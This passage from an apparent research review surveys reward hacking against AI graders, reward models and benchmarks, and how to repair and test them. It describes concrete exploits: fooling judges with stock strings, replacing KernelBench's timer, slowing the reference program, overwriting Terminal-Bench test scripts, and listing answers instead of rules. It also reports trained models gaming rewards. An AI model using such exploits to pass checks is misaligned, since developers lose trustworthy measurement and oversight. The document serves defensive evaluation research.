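The rate for the judge in the second row fell from 99.1% to zero on strings from the same family as its training examples, but the judge was no better against strings from elsewhere. A team that tested only on the familiar strings would have concluded that the problem was solved. Ten phrases chosen by hand helped more than the large unsorted pool. In a later test, 3,954 newly found strings fooled the best version on 12.3% of questions, so its improvement seems to be real.

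However, this evidence comes only from Omni-Judge, and sorting by mechanism made no difference on judges built from Qwen models. Omni-Judge's weakness was also unusually simple, since leaving out every string that contained formatting markers, verdict words or similar giveaways reduced the original 30.4% to 1.4%. Cleaning the responses with software before the judge read them might therefore have removed much of the weakness. The same filter barely helped Qwen3-30B, which a single everyday word of acknowledgement could fool on at least half the questions in every dataset.

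Retraining the judge also helped in reinforcement learning. With the original Qwen3-30B as judge, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K collapsed into wrong answers that the judge accepted, but none did with the retrained judge. Reward hacking persisted when Li, Wu and Liu trained a 7B model or used a different judge, so these results don't show that the repair works everywhere.

### A general check from one observed attack

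*Gaia2* describes a similar problem and a different repair. The benchmark's grader compares an agent's actions in simulated phone apps with a reference sequence. Details such as email addresses must match exactly, while a judging model assesses free text. During reinforcement learning with this grader, the agent found an exploit in search tasks, where the only action to compare is the final message to the user. The agent filled this message with increasingly complicated template code that contained no information, and the judge accepted it.

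The team added a "style" check that applies to messages in any task, instead of the narrower fix of banning that code syntax. They reported that it stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. The check doesn't depend on what the agent writes in place of an answer, so it should cover much more than the observed attack. But the evidence is a brief report on the team's own training runs, and it gives no attack success rates. It also includes no test of nonsense written in good style, so a model that learned to write fluent, empty prose would be a natural next variant.

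The team acknowledged that its tests with deliberately edited runs "only catch anticipated behaviors". Reinforcement learning found an exploit that the team hadn't anticipated, as it had for Zhao and colleagues. A short training run against a learned grader is probably one of the best sources of first examples, from which people can describe an exploit class.

### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

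Many tasks have no reference answer, so developers often write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions the drug's main side effect", and have a judging model decide which criteria a response meets. The weakness may be in the judge, which may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or in the rubric, which may leave out something important even if the judge applies it correctly.

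In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 re-mark the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

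With the weak judge, the share of wrong new credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Stronger judges therefore help, but even a judge that agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria before training kept wrongly rewarding some responses.

Across 53,447 wrong credits, Mahmoud and colleagues found three recurring kinds of error, each of which translates easily into a template:

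| Judge's error | Share | A template for variants |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | the criterion requires several things, and the response supplies only some of them |
| Treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | the response hints at the required claim, or leaves out the required reason |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | the response discusses the topic or a related idea, but not the specific claim |

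The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportion of errors in each category was nearly the same for both judges and both subjects, and changed little during training. Class-level templates based on one judge's errors should therefore also be useful for testing another. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the error descriptions that the categories came from, so some of the regularity may reflect how that model describes errors.

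These variants can't reveal gaps in the rubric, so Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three reference models compare responses from before and after training. Even though the strong judge had guided the training, the reference models preferred the trained model's medical responses on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

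The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A response could therefore gain points by adding material and lose few if that material was false. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, not a demonstrated cause. They also ran each training setup only once, and their reference models could share blind spots with the judges.

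Testers therefore need two classes. The first is judge errors, where a variant loses its reward when a stronger judge applies the same rubric. The second is rubric gaps, where a variant keeps its reward under the stronger judge but is plainly a bad answer, and the repair is to add or reweight criteria. A template for the second class could take a good response and add confident false statements on points that the rubric doesn't mention. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on one fixed pattern of stock content. That may well make exploits harder to learn, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

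### Retraining reward models over several rounds

Reward models also have separate weaknesses that don't all respond to the same repair. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built 1,203 pairs of good and bad responses covering 13 patterns, such as citing fake authority or removing necessary caveats. Eight reward models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but failures were much more common on some patterns. One model scored 100% on one pattern of broken reasoning and 21% on removed caveats.

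The reward models in the study compute a score as r = w · h, where h is a list of numbers representing the response and w is a list of weights. To repair a model, Liu and colleagues took the pairs where it had preferred the bad response and, for each of the three or four worst patterns, averaged the difference in h between the bad and good responses. Each average is a direction associated with an exploit. They then subtracted from w the part that lies along those directions and left the rest of the model unchanged.

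In the paper's detailed results, the edit raised the average preference for good responses on the targeted patterns from 62% to 86% across the eight models, though the paper's summary gives a slightly smaller gain. On the other patterns, the preference went from 80% to 81%, so the edit had little effect there, good or bad. A suite that tested only the targeted patterns would therefore greatly overstate how robust the repaired model was. The edit could also give testers a rough version of B, since it removes one suspected weakness without retraining.

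Adversarial training can find exploits without anyone naming the patterns first. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train an attacking model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores badly. They take the disagreement as a sign that the response is poor. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Some of the successful responses had no punctuation, for example, and others had random text in the middle.

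In each round of this training, the developers add about 1,000 pairs to the original data, each with an ordinary response marked as better than an adversarial one. They then train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning with the repaired models could run for three times as many steps as with conventional ones without showing reward hacking, which is good independent evidence of improvement. The attack's failure is weaker evidence, because it shows only that this method could no longer find exploits. The method relied on disagreement between two reward models, so it could never have found an exploit that worked on both.

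*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a separate *auditor* to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activity. An attacking model is trained to earn high rewards while evading detection by the auditor. The two improve together in many small updates instead of distinct rounds, so there is no figure for the improvement per round. The auditor also trains on a library of past exploits, which is designed to avoid saturation by keeping the exploits the auditor still misses and dropping those it recognises easily.

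During ordinary training, the auditor then reduces the reward for responses that it considers exploits. The table shows the results for one model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training setup | Gives in to a user who disagrees | Average length in tokens | Cheats on coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
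| Reward model retrained once on the attacker's examples | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues argue that the auditor outperforms a single retraining because it monitors continuously, while a model can eventually get around a one-time fix. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the auditor stops learning before the final training begins. The comparison doesn't show whether the auditor's advantage comes from its many earlier updates, its access to the reward model's internal activity, or both.

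Their transfer tests suggest a way to draw class boundaries when there is no code to inspect. If learning to catch one kind of exploit helps an auditor catch another, the two probably share some of the underlying weakness. Auditors trained to catch responses that flatter the user were also fairly good at catching padded ones, and vice versa, scoring 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Transfer to or from cheating on coding tests was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. By this standard, flattery and padding are closely related, while cheating on coding tests needs its own class and examples.

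## Repairing the grader against the whole class

KernelBench, the benchmark of GPU programs, scores speed as well as correctness. Its grader times the submitted program and a reference version, then divides the reference version's time by the submitted program's time. Zhong and colleagues describe an exploit in which the submitted code replaces the timing function with one that always returns zero. The grader then reports an infinite speed-up for an unoptimised program.

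The quickest repair is to check that the timing function is still the original. That stops the recorded exploit, but an attacker can still slow down the reference without changing the timer. In one run, an attacking model found the reference program in memory and made it do pointless multiplications before each timed call, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. A broader repair would run the submission and the reference in separate processes, so that the submission couldn't reach the reference.

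The table lists five kinds of repair, roughly in order of how much of a class they remove:

| Repair | What it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Block one exploit | the recorded exploit and close copies | every other route through the same weakness |
| Scan for known patterns | the listed patterns, in every task at once | the same mistake written differently |
| Check the result itself | faked evidence of success | tampering with whatever the new check observes |
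| Require the same verdict on equivalent versions of the task | answers tied to incidental details of one version | shortcuts that work on every version |
| Remove the access the class depends on | everything that needs that access | exploits inside permitted outputs, and badly chosen criteria |

This order is only a rule of thumb, because the right repair depends on the weakness. Removing access would not have fixed the disk-cloning grader, which needed a check that the copy was independent of the original.

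### Scanning for known patterns

A scan can search the agent's work or the grader's own code. Searching the agent's work is fragile because an agent can do the same thing with different words, sometimes without meaning to. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must replace a leaked access key without opening a file that holds other services' secrets. Claude agents opened the file in 11 of 24 runs, usually while searching the whole project folder for other copies of the key. The search command didn't name the file, so a scan for its name would have found nothing. Ghosh's grader caught these runs because it checks the operating system's record of opened files.

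Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, scan graders instead. Their system generates training tasks for agents that operate ordinary desktop and web applications. One model builds the starting state of each task and a correctly finished state. A second model, which can't see the first one's scripts, writes the grader. Software then searches the grader's code for six forbidden patterns:

- setting a flag such as "chart verified" to true without computing anything
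- giving a flag a placeholder value and later adding it to the score
- returning half or full marks without inspecting the environment
- awarding points because a file exists, whatever it contains
- calling an external program, whose result an agent could easily fake
- awarding points under a comment that claims a check, with no code to perform it

If there is a match, the grader goes back for rewriting. The system discards the task if the two models haven't produced a satisfactory version after five rounds. The grader must also give zero to the starting state and full marks to the finished one.

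The scan keeps these six patterns out of all 32,112 tasks in the collection, and an agent in training can't evade it by rewording its output. But it matches patterns in a grader's code without assessing what the code means. A grader that checks that a file exists and isn't empty would presumably pass the fourth rule, even though an agent could satisfy that grader with a page of nonsense. Testing the grader on the starting and finished states wouldn't reveal this flaw, because neither state is an exploit.

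Wang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the scan can miss checks that are too loose. They therefore also have a strong model attempt each task. They then compare the grader's score with the verdict of a judging model that looks at the final screen. If the two keep disagreeing, the grader goes back for revision.

### Checking the result

Terminal Wrench records an exploit from a task in which a background service has to wait for its data disk when the computer starts. The agent had to add a line to the service's configuration file, but it added the line as a comment, which the computer ignores. The grader accepted the file because it only searched for the text. A better grader would query the system to find out what the service waits for. This would reject the comment and any other way of including the text without its effect.

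Attackers can respond by tampering with whatever the better check observes. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which the agent has to fix a program that shuts down worker processes, including one that it must stop by force. The first exploit wrote fake shutdown messages to a log. After a repair made the grader check the real processes, the next exploit rewrote that worker so that it exited without being forced, and later exploits replaced the workers with fake ones. The last repair removed the submitted program's permission to change the worker scripts. All three attacks in the following round failed.

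### Requiring the same verdict on equivalent versions

Some exploits depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as the names of the objects in a puzzle. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), a model receives descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and has to find a rule that separates them. A good answer might be "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual grader applies the proposed rule to the listed trains and checks the resulting labels. A model can therefore get every label right without stating a rule, by listing the answers as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" and so on.

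The repaired grader renames the trains and cars, keeps their colours, lengths and directions, and runs the same answer on the renamed task. An answer must be correct on both the original and the renamed task to pass. An answer that is correct only on the original is a shortcut. The red-car rule passes both tests, but the list fails the second because train 0 no longer exists.

The renaming test catches shortcuts that a scan for bare lists would miss. For example, GPT-5 wrote one answer as a rule that a train goes east if it contains this particular car, or that one, through a long series of named cars. Across 1,000 tasks, Helff and colleagues found 4 shortcuts from GPT-5, more than 80 from GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting, and 368 from GPT-5 nano. Most were on the harder tasks.

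They also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, changing only the grader. With the ordinary grader, the model's reward began to diverge from its score on the renamed tasks around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. With the stricter grader, the gap stayed close to zero.

This is direct evidence that the ordinary grader produced the shortcuts and that the repair removed the incentive for them. But it comes from one kind of puzzle and a fairly small model, and the gap measures only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could avoid names by describing each eastbound train by its full combination of colours and lengths. That answer would still pass after renaming, even though it would be closer to a list of the trains than a general rule. The grader would need new trains or a limit on the rule's length to catch it.

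Other tasks need a different kind of equivalent version. In a KernelBench exploit that Zeng and colleagues describe, the grader reused the same input, so the submitted program computed its answer once and returned the stored copy in every timed run. The fix was to supply a fresh input for each run. Whoever designs such a check has to know which changes leave the correct answer valid, which is much easier for a logic puzzle than for a request to tidy a spreadsheet.

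### Separating the grader from the agent

Many exploits need access to something the grader uses, such as its test files, its tools or the place where it writes the score. *Grader separation* removes that access. The grader runs in an environment the AI system can't alter and receives only the declared outputs.

Zeng and colleagues automate the conversion. Their software runs the reference solution in a throwaway copy of the environment and records which files change to make a first list of outputs. After an agent finishes, the system copies only the listed files into a clean environment that contains the grader, and scores them there. The first list is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working folder, which can be too much. In a task to fix a bug in an astronomy library, that folder also contained tests, so a submission could still replace the genuine tests until a later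 repair narrowed the list.

Testing the separation is more sensible than trusting the configuration. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes a setup in which the grader sits on its own network and holds a marker string. Each set of measurements starts only if the supervising computer can fetch the marker and the agent's container tries and fails, even when given the grader's exact address. The container must also be unable to read the grader's files from its own disk.

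Separation is harder when the grader has to run the submitted code, as KernelBench does to time it, because the code then runs inside the grader's environment. Ghosh runs such code under an account with few permissions, in a sandbox where it can't read the hidden tests. Each test runs in its own process, which returns only the answer to that test, so printing "all tests passed" doesn't raise the code's score.

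### What six kinds of isolation remove

Zheng and colleagues estimated how well each of six common protections would work if a benchmark used it alone. For each of the 419 exploit episodes in their corpus, they judged whether each protection would have made the agent's route impossible. They did this separately for the seven integrity dimensions described earlier. A task counted as protected on a dimension only if the protection stopped every episode that involved it.

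| Protection used alone | Main effect on exposed tasks |
|---|---|
| Separate grader environment | removes 82–95% on each of the first four dimensions |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | achieves most of the separate environment's effect on hidden material (I1) |
| Agent runs without administrator rights | removes about half on hidden material (I1) and on control of the grader (I2) |
| Read-only task files | removes about a third on control of the grader (I2) |
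| Restricting system calls and privileges | removes about 2% |
| Blocking network access | removes about 2% |

Only the separate environment removed any exposure to undeclared files (I3) or to scores from untrusted sources (I4).

No protection helped with mishandled failures (I5) or with criteria that miss the point of the task (I7). Isolation controls who can reach the grader, while these flaws are in how the grader interprets what it receives. To fix mishandled failures, developers can make failure the default, so that a submission passes only if every required test reports success. To fix criteria that miss the point, they have to rewrite the criteria or check the result more directly. The Lean exploit, which was inside a permitted file, also got past a separate grader.

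These percentages describe past exploits, and nobody reran the agents with the protections in place. An agent that loses one route may find another, so more tasks could stay exploitable than the table implies. Blocking the network has a small effect here because most exploits in this corpus were local, although the agent that downloaded the customer-matching answers from a public repository did need a connection.

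Zheng and colleagues also checked the protections against a simplified mathematical model of the grading process. In the model, a separate environment completely blocks undeclared material from reaching the grader, but some recorded exploits got such material through anyway. The model treats each submitted file as a single unit, so it can't represent material hidden inside a permitted file, and a proof about a grader covers only the submissions its model can represent.

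### Automating the repairs

Zhong and colleagues published a method in June 2026 that finds and repairs exploits automatically. It gives language models three roles:

1. The *hacker* tries to earn the full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts per round and can read about its earlier failures.
2. The *fixer* studies a successful exploit and edits the grader or the task's environment to block it.
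3. The *solver* attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the repair stays. If it fails, the system discards the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.

In the next round, the hacker attacks the repaired grader. The loop ends after ten rounds, or earlier if the hacker has no new attacks to try, though stopping early doesn't prove that no exploits remain.

Two additions help the loop cover more of a class. One is to show the hacker the grader's source code, which the agents scored later won't see. This helps a fairly weak hacker find flaws that a stronger one might otherwise discover later. Hackers with the code twice succeeded by slowing down the reference program, a trick that none of 49 attempts without the code found.

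The other addition is a shared store of repairs. When a fixer changes code that many tasks share, it can add the change to the store for other fixers to adopt. Over 100 KernelBench tasks, the store collected 171 changes. The final grader for the first task contained 15 of them, all from work on other tasks. These changes, among other things, put the reference and the submission in separate processes, protected the timing and made the random inputs unpredictable. Sharing works well here because all these tasks use the same grading code.

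### Results on KernelBench and Terminal-Bench

The main measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of deliberate attempts to exploit a grader that earn the reward. In *hinted* attempts, the attacker gets a description of a known exploit. In *unhinted* attempts, it gets only the task and an instruction to cheat. Gemini 3 Flash was both hacker and fixer, and Zhong and colleagues tested the repaired graders with stronger models:

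| Benchmark and tester | Hinted attacks that succeed | Unhinted attacks that succeed | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% → 0% | 76% → 0% | 98% → 98% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% → 0% | 61% → 0% | 90% → 92% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% → 39% | 39% → 17% | 76.1% → 65.2% |

The KernelBench figures for honest attempts come from a version of the grader that the researchers had relaxed after the loop finished.

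The hints for KernelBench covered 15 strategies from public reports, none of which the hacker or fixer had seen, so the fall to zero is good evidence that the repairs blocked whole classes of exploits and not only the hacker's own. Both additions contributed. With neither, 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's hinted attacks still succeeded, compared with 6% with only the shared repairs and 2% with only the source code.

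The result has two limits. An attack counted as successful only if it produced a reported speed-up of at least 12 times, so smaller fake gains went uncounted. The researchers also generated the attacks once and scored the same programs against each version of the grader. That is reasonable for attackers who get no feedback, but a model in training gets feedback through its reward and could keep adjusting an exploit until the repaired grader accepted it.

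The loop did much less against the hinted attacks on Terminal-Bench. All eight hints involve hijacking the tools or the environment around the grader, for example by replacing the command shell. The most effective attack leaves behind a background process that waits for the test script to appear and then overwrites it. It succeeded 87.3% of the time before the repairs and 72.9% afterwards. On about 92% of the 77 tasks, at least one of the eight attacks still worked.

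The likely reason is that the grader still ran in the agent's container, so the fixer was adding checks without removing the agent's access. Zeng and colleagues later moved the graders for a different set of Terminal-Bench tasks to a separate environment. Before any other repairs, this cut the success rate of the same eight hints from 95.4% to 18.3% for Claude Opus 5, although attacks by models that could read the grader's code still nearly always worked. For this class, removing the access worked far better than ten rounds of patches.

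A repair can also introduce a weakness. When the loop used shared repairs but didn't show the hacker the source code, the hinted success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 42.9% to 50.7%, not counting attempts that turned out to be honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the repairs had added scripts that a hijacked tool could exploit. The entire suite, including exploits that an earlier version blocked, is therefore worth running after every repair.

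Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the grader. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. From inside the container, a file destroyed this way looks the same as one the agent deleted without overwriting. The maintainers would have to give the grader access to the underlying disk or drop the requirement.

### When repairs reject honest work

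Attack success rates can't reveal *over-restriction*, a repair that blocks exploits but also rejects legitimate solutions. It happened on both benchmarks.

On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved computing time by using the reference solution as the solver, so nobody noticed that the repair mentioned earlier blocked a legitimate way of loading code that the task instructions demonstrate. By the last round, the grader rejected every honest solution from both testing models.

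The researchers then showed the fixer one honest solution that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it through. The fixer removed two restrictions, and the researchers applied the same change to graders from earlier rounds. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Round | Hinted attacks that succeed, before relaxing | Honest attempts accepted, before relaxing | Hinted attacks that succeed, after relaxing | Honest attempts accepted, after relaxing |
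|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0% | 41% | 98% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 11 | 0% | 94% | 0% | 98% |
| 13 (final) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

At round 5, the grader's resistance to these attacks came mostly from the two restrictions. The hinted success rate of 5% overstated the progress, because the grader was also rejecting every honest attempt. When it was relaxed to stop doing that, 41% of the attacks succeeded. From round 8 onwards, the relaxed grader was just as resistant as the restricted one, so the restrictions added nothing to the other repairs.

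The brief recovery in round 11 happened because a fixer tried its own honest solution while importing shared repairs, saw it fail, and narrowed the restriction. Later imports from other tasks overwrote the correction. A shared store can therefore spread an over-restrictive repair as easily as a good one.

On Terminal-Bench, acceptance of honest work fell by 11 percentage points even though a model acted as the solver. The solver tries each repaired task once, so a repair can survive even if only one honest approach still works. For example, in a task about debugging a statistical model, one repair compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This stopped exploits that faked a success message, but also rejected solutions that legitimately changed the formula the program was optimising.

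The most protective setup also reduced honest acceptance the most. In a comparison on the same tasks, using both additions cut the unhinted success rate from 42.3% to 16.9% and honest acceptance by 14.5 points. Using only the shared repairs cut the unhinted rate almost as far, to 22.3%, and honest acceptance by just 2.2 points, but this was the setup in which hinted attacks became more successful.

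Developers can catch much of this by checking each repair against two kinds of honest solution. *Replayed* solutions are past successes that the new grader must still accept. They take little compute to run but cover only approaches that somebody has already tried. A *fresh* solution comes from a model that attempts the task from the original instructions, without seeing the reference or the grader's code.

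Zeng and colleagues describe a repair to the grader for a task that involved writing a command-line program to classify images. The repair narrowed the list of files that the grader would receive. All 11 replayed solutions passed, but a fresh solution failed because it had put part of its program in a file that wasn't on the list. The system rejected the repair, and the fixer added the missing file while keeping its new checks against cheating.

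They also measured what happens without these checks. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, the original graders accepted 93.1% of Claude Opus 5's honest attempts. After repairs checked with replayed solutions, fresh solutions and a model that reviewed each change, the graders accepted 91.2%. Without any of the three checks, they accepted 71.2%. Dropping only the replays lowered acceptance to 87.6%, while dropping only the fresh solutions made no real difference (91.5%). The image-classifier case shows that a fresh attempt can catch problems the replays miss, but on these tasks the other two checks seem to have prevented most of the wrongful rejections.

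The variety of the honest solutions probably matters more than their number. In round 11 of the KernelBench experiment, the grader accepted 94% of Gemini's honest attempts and only 22% of Claude's. One of the repairs had broken code that managed its own connection to a mathematics library. Claude tended to write such code, while Gemini used PyTorch's connection. A developer who had checked the repairs only with Gemini's solutions would have thought the grader was nearly fine.

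## Whether class-level suites stay informative longer than exploit libraries

A saturated suite can't show whether the grader is sound or only blocks the exploits in the suite. To find out, developers need a second measurement that doesn't depend on the suite.

### Measuring saturation

The *rejection rate* is the share of the suite's exploits that the grader rejects. The other measurement is the success rate of a *fresh attacker*, a model that took no part in the repairs, hasn't seen the suite, and makes a fixed number of deliberate attempts to exploit the current grader. A suite is saturated when its rejection rate is close to 100%. A saturated suite is also misleading if the fresh attacker's success rate isn't close to zero.

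| Rejection rate | Fresh attacker | What the developers have |
|---|---|---|
| well below 100% | often succeeds | a suite that can still guide repairs |
| near 100% | almost never succeeds | a saturated suite, and no route that this attacker can find |
| near 100% | often succeeds | a saturated and misleading suite |
| well below 100% | almost never succeeds | a suite with exploits that this attacker misses |

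*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) makes a similar distinction for ordinary AI benchmarks. Saturation is good news if models can now do the task reliably, but a problem if it only means the test can no longer distinguish between models.

The case in the bottom row does occur. Rajan found flaws in the scientific graders by damaging correct answers after an attacking agent had failed. A fresh attacker is therefore a useful but imperfect check on a suite.

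The attacker's success rate depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In their October 2026 study, Zeng and colleagues tested the graders of 53 KernelBench tasks after separating them from the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every unhinted attempt and every hinted one. When it could read the grader's source code, it succeeded in 96.9% of attempts. A team that skipped the grader-aware attempts would have declared these graders sound. (The repaired KernelBench graders in the June study by Zhong and colleagues also stopped every documented attack, but the models that tested them never saw the source.)

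A model in training doesn't normally see the source either, but it makes many attempts and gets feedback on each. The grader-aware rate is probably best read as a pessimistic estimate of what such a model, or a stronger one, could eventually find.

The result also depends on whether the developers count attempts or tasks. Further repairs to the KernelBench graders cut Sol's grader-aware rate from 96.9% to 62.9% of attempts, but Sol still succeeded at least once on 90.6% of the tasks. The share of tasks is more worrying for a training environment, because a single success can be enough to reinforce the exploit.

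"Near 100%" and "near zero" need fixed thresholds, preferably chosen before anyone sees the results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, notes that nobody knows whether benchmarks are losing their usefulness faster than they used to. Finding out would require a definition of usefulness fixed in advance, dated score histories, and uncertainty estimates. Exploit suites seem to have no dated score histories yet, so the evidence on how long they stay informative is indirect.

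### What a template adds and where it runs out

A bug in ordinary software illustrates the arguments for and against class-level suites. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes a flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An attacker could name a file in an archive so that the library wrote it outside the destination folder. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that each file's full path began with the path of the destination folder.

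The check compared characters instead of folders. If the destination was called "target", a file bound for a neighbouring folder called "target_old" passed the check because its path began with the same letters. The maintainers fixed this in 2025.

Here is how three possible suites would have scored the two fixes:

| Suite | 2016 fix | 2025 fix |
|---|---|---|
| The one archive that somebody reported | all rejected | all rejected |
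| A template that varies how many folders up the path climbs | all rejected | all rejected |
| A template that varies where the file lands, neighbouring folders included | some accepted | all rejected |

The bottom row is the reason to use class-level suites. A template can cover an exploit that nobody has recorded, so it can still distinguish a partial fix from a complete one after the recorded exploit stops working.

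Relying on a single recording is also risky because it may be a poor guide to its exploit class. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four types of weakness in 21 text games and found that models cheated at very different rates even within one type, because some planted bugs were easier to find and exploit than others. This evidence is indirect, since the study measured how often models cheat rather than how well graders resist cheating.

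The middle row is evidence against class-level suites staying informative longer, because its template could produce a thousand archives and still reveal no more than the single recording. A generator with fixed slots amounts to a longer list of exploits, and once the grader blocks every mechanism on that list, new variants add nothing. The template in the bottom row does better only because its author made the landing place a slot, which is easy to think of once the flaw is public. Ray concedes a similar limit in the fuzzing experiments, where the fixed templates cover the targeted bugs reproducibly but don't model the range of outputs that a trained language model would produce.

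*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* reports that test set size is one of the strongest predictors of lower saturation in ordinary benchmarks. But a larger test mainly makes small differences between scores easier to distinguish from noise, and a suite in which the grader rejects everything has no differences left to measure. The study's other recommendations apply better to such suites: refreshing the test regularly, collecting new cases by attack, and rotating hidden subsets.

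Even a template with all the right slots covers only its own class. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much can lie outside the known classes. The researchers trained a model to score well under simulated regulations in fields such as finance and healthcare. After each round, their system wrote a patch for every successful loophole and added it to the rules.

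In 32 simulations based on real regulations, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that authorities had later closed. Of its distinct strategies in those simulations, 13% matched no known loophole. The share was 34% in 20 invented cases where the researchers had planted the loopholes. A suite built from the known loopholes would have missed these unmatched strategies, however many variants it contained.

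The 34% probably overestimates the share of new classes, because a strategy counted as new if a judging model couldn't match it to a known loophole, and some of these strategies may not be real loopholes. Regulations are also much vaguer than most graders. Still, Liu and colleagues report that the cycle of loopholes and patches didn't settle down, because each patch redirected the search towards subtler loopholes.

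### Patching ten benchmarks and auditing them again

A small exploit library can quickly become misleading, as an experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. Their auditing tool, BenchJack, exploited all ten agent benchmarks, and a coding agent then patched the benchmarks. When the researchers replayed the original exploits, the hack rate (the share of tasks on which an exploit earns the reward) fell to nearly zero.

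They then ran BenchJack again on the patched benchmarks to look for new exploits. Only four patches had cut the hack rate by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, among others, were still highly exploitable. By the measure above, the replay was saturated on almost every benchmark and badly misleading on most.

The patching agent had both the exploit and BenchJack's list of the flaws behind it, which is roughly the class description this approach calls for. So a description didn't guarantee a repair that held. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the benchmarks. For example, when the agent and the grader run in the same process, a patch to the code can't put a boundary between them.

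They continued with four benchmarks that had looked more securely designed in that first round: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of patching and auditing, the hack rate was under 10% on all four, and BenchJack could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld.

This is encouraging, but the choice of benchmarks makes the method look better than it is, since the first round had already shown that patches worked on them. The attacker and the patcher both ran on Claude Code, so they would tend to miss the same flaws. The charts also track only hack rates, so some of the improvement could come from over-restriction, which was the problem with KernelBench's apparently excellent graders in the June study.

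### Known attacks after a change of design

Zeng and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how a fixed catalogue of attacks ages. They ran their repair loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks for up to 15 rounds, using a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as both attacker and repairer. They then attacked the graders with stronger models, three times per task for each kind of attack. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded:

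| State of the grader | Unhinted attacks | Hinted attacks | Grader-aware attacks | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separated from the agent | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
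| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Hints helped Opus 5 considerably on the original graders, but after separation it was less successful with hints than without them. The same reversal happened with Sol (3.9% with hints, 19.9% without) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (3.3% with hints, 19.9% without). The eight hints rely on access that separation mostly removes. The attackers could adapt the hints, but they probably used many of their attempts on routes that no longer existed.

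The known catalogue therefore understated the remaining risk. The gap was even wider on SETA, where Sol succeeded in 3.0% of hinted attempts and 46.9% of unhinted ones after separation.

This result weakens the case for class-level suites as well as for exploit libraries. Each hint explained a mechanism and the assumption it broke, and the attacker had to build a new exploit for its given task, which is much closer to drawing variants from eight classes than to replaying eight recorded exploits. One design change closed most of those classes at once, and after that the catalogue was little help in anticipating the others.

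Repeated attacks can also stop yielding improvements. Zeng and colleagues ran a version of the loop in which Luna couldn't read the grader's code. Opus 5's unhinted success rate was 26.8% after two rounds and 25.8% after fifteen. When Luna could read the code, the rate had fallen to 12.1% by the end.

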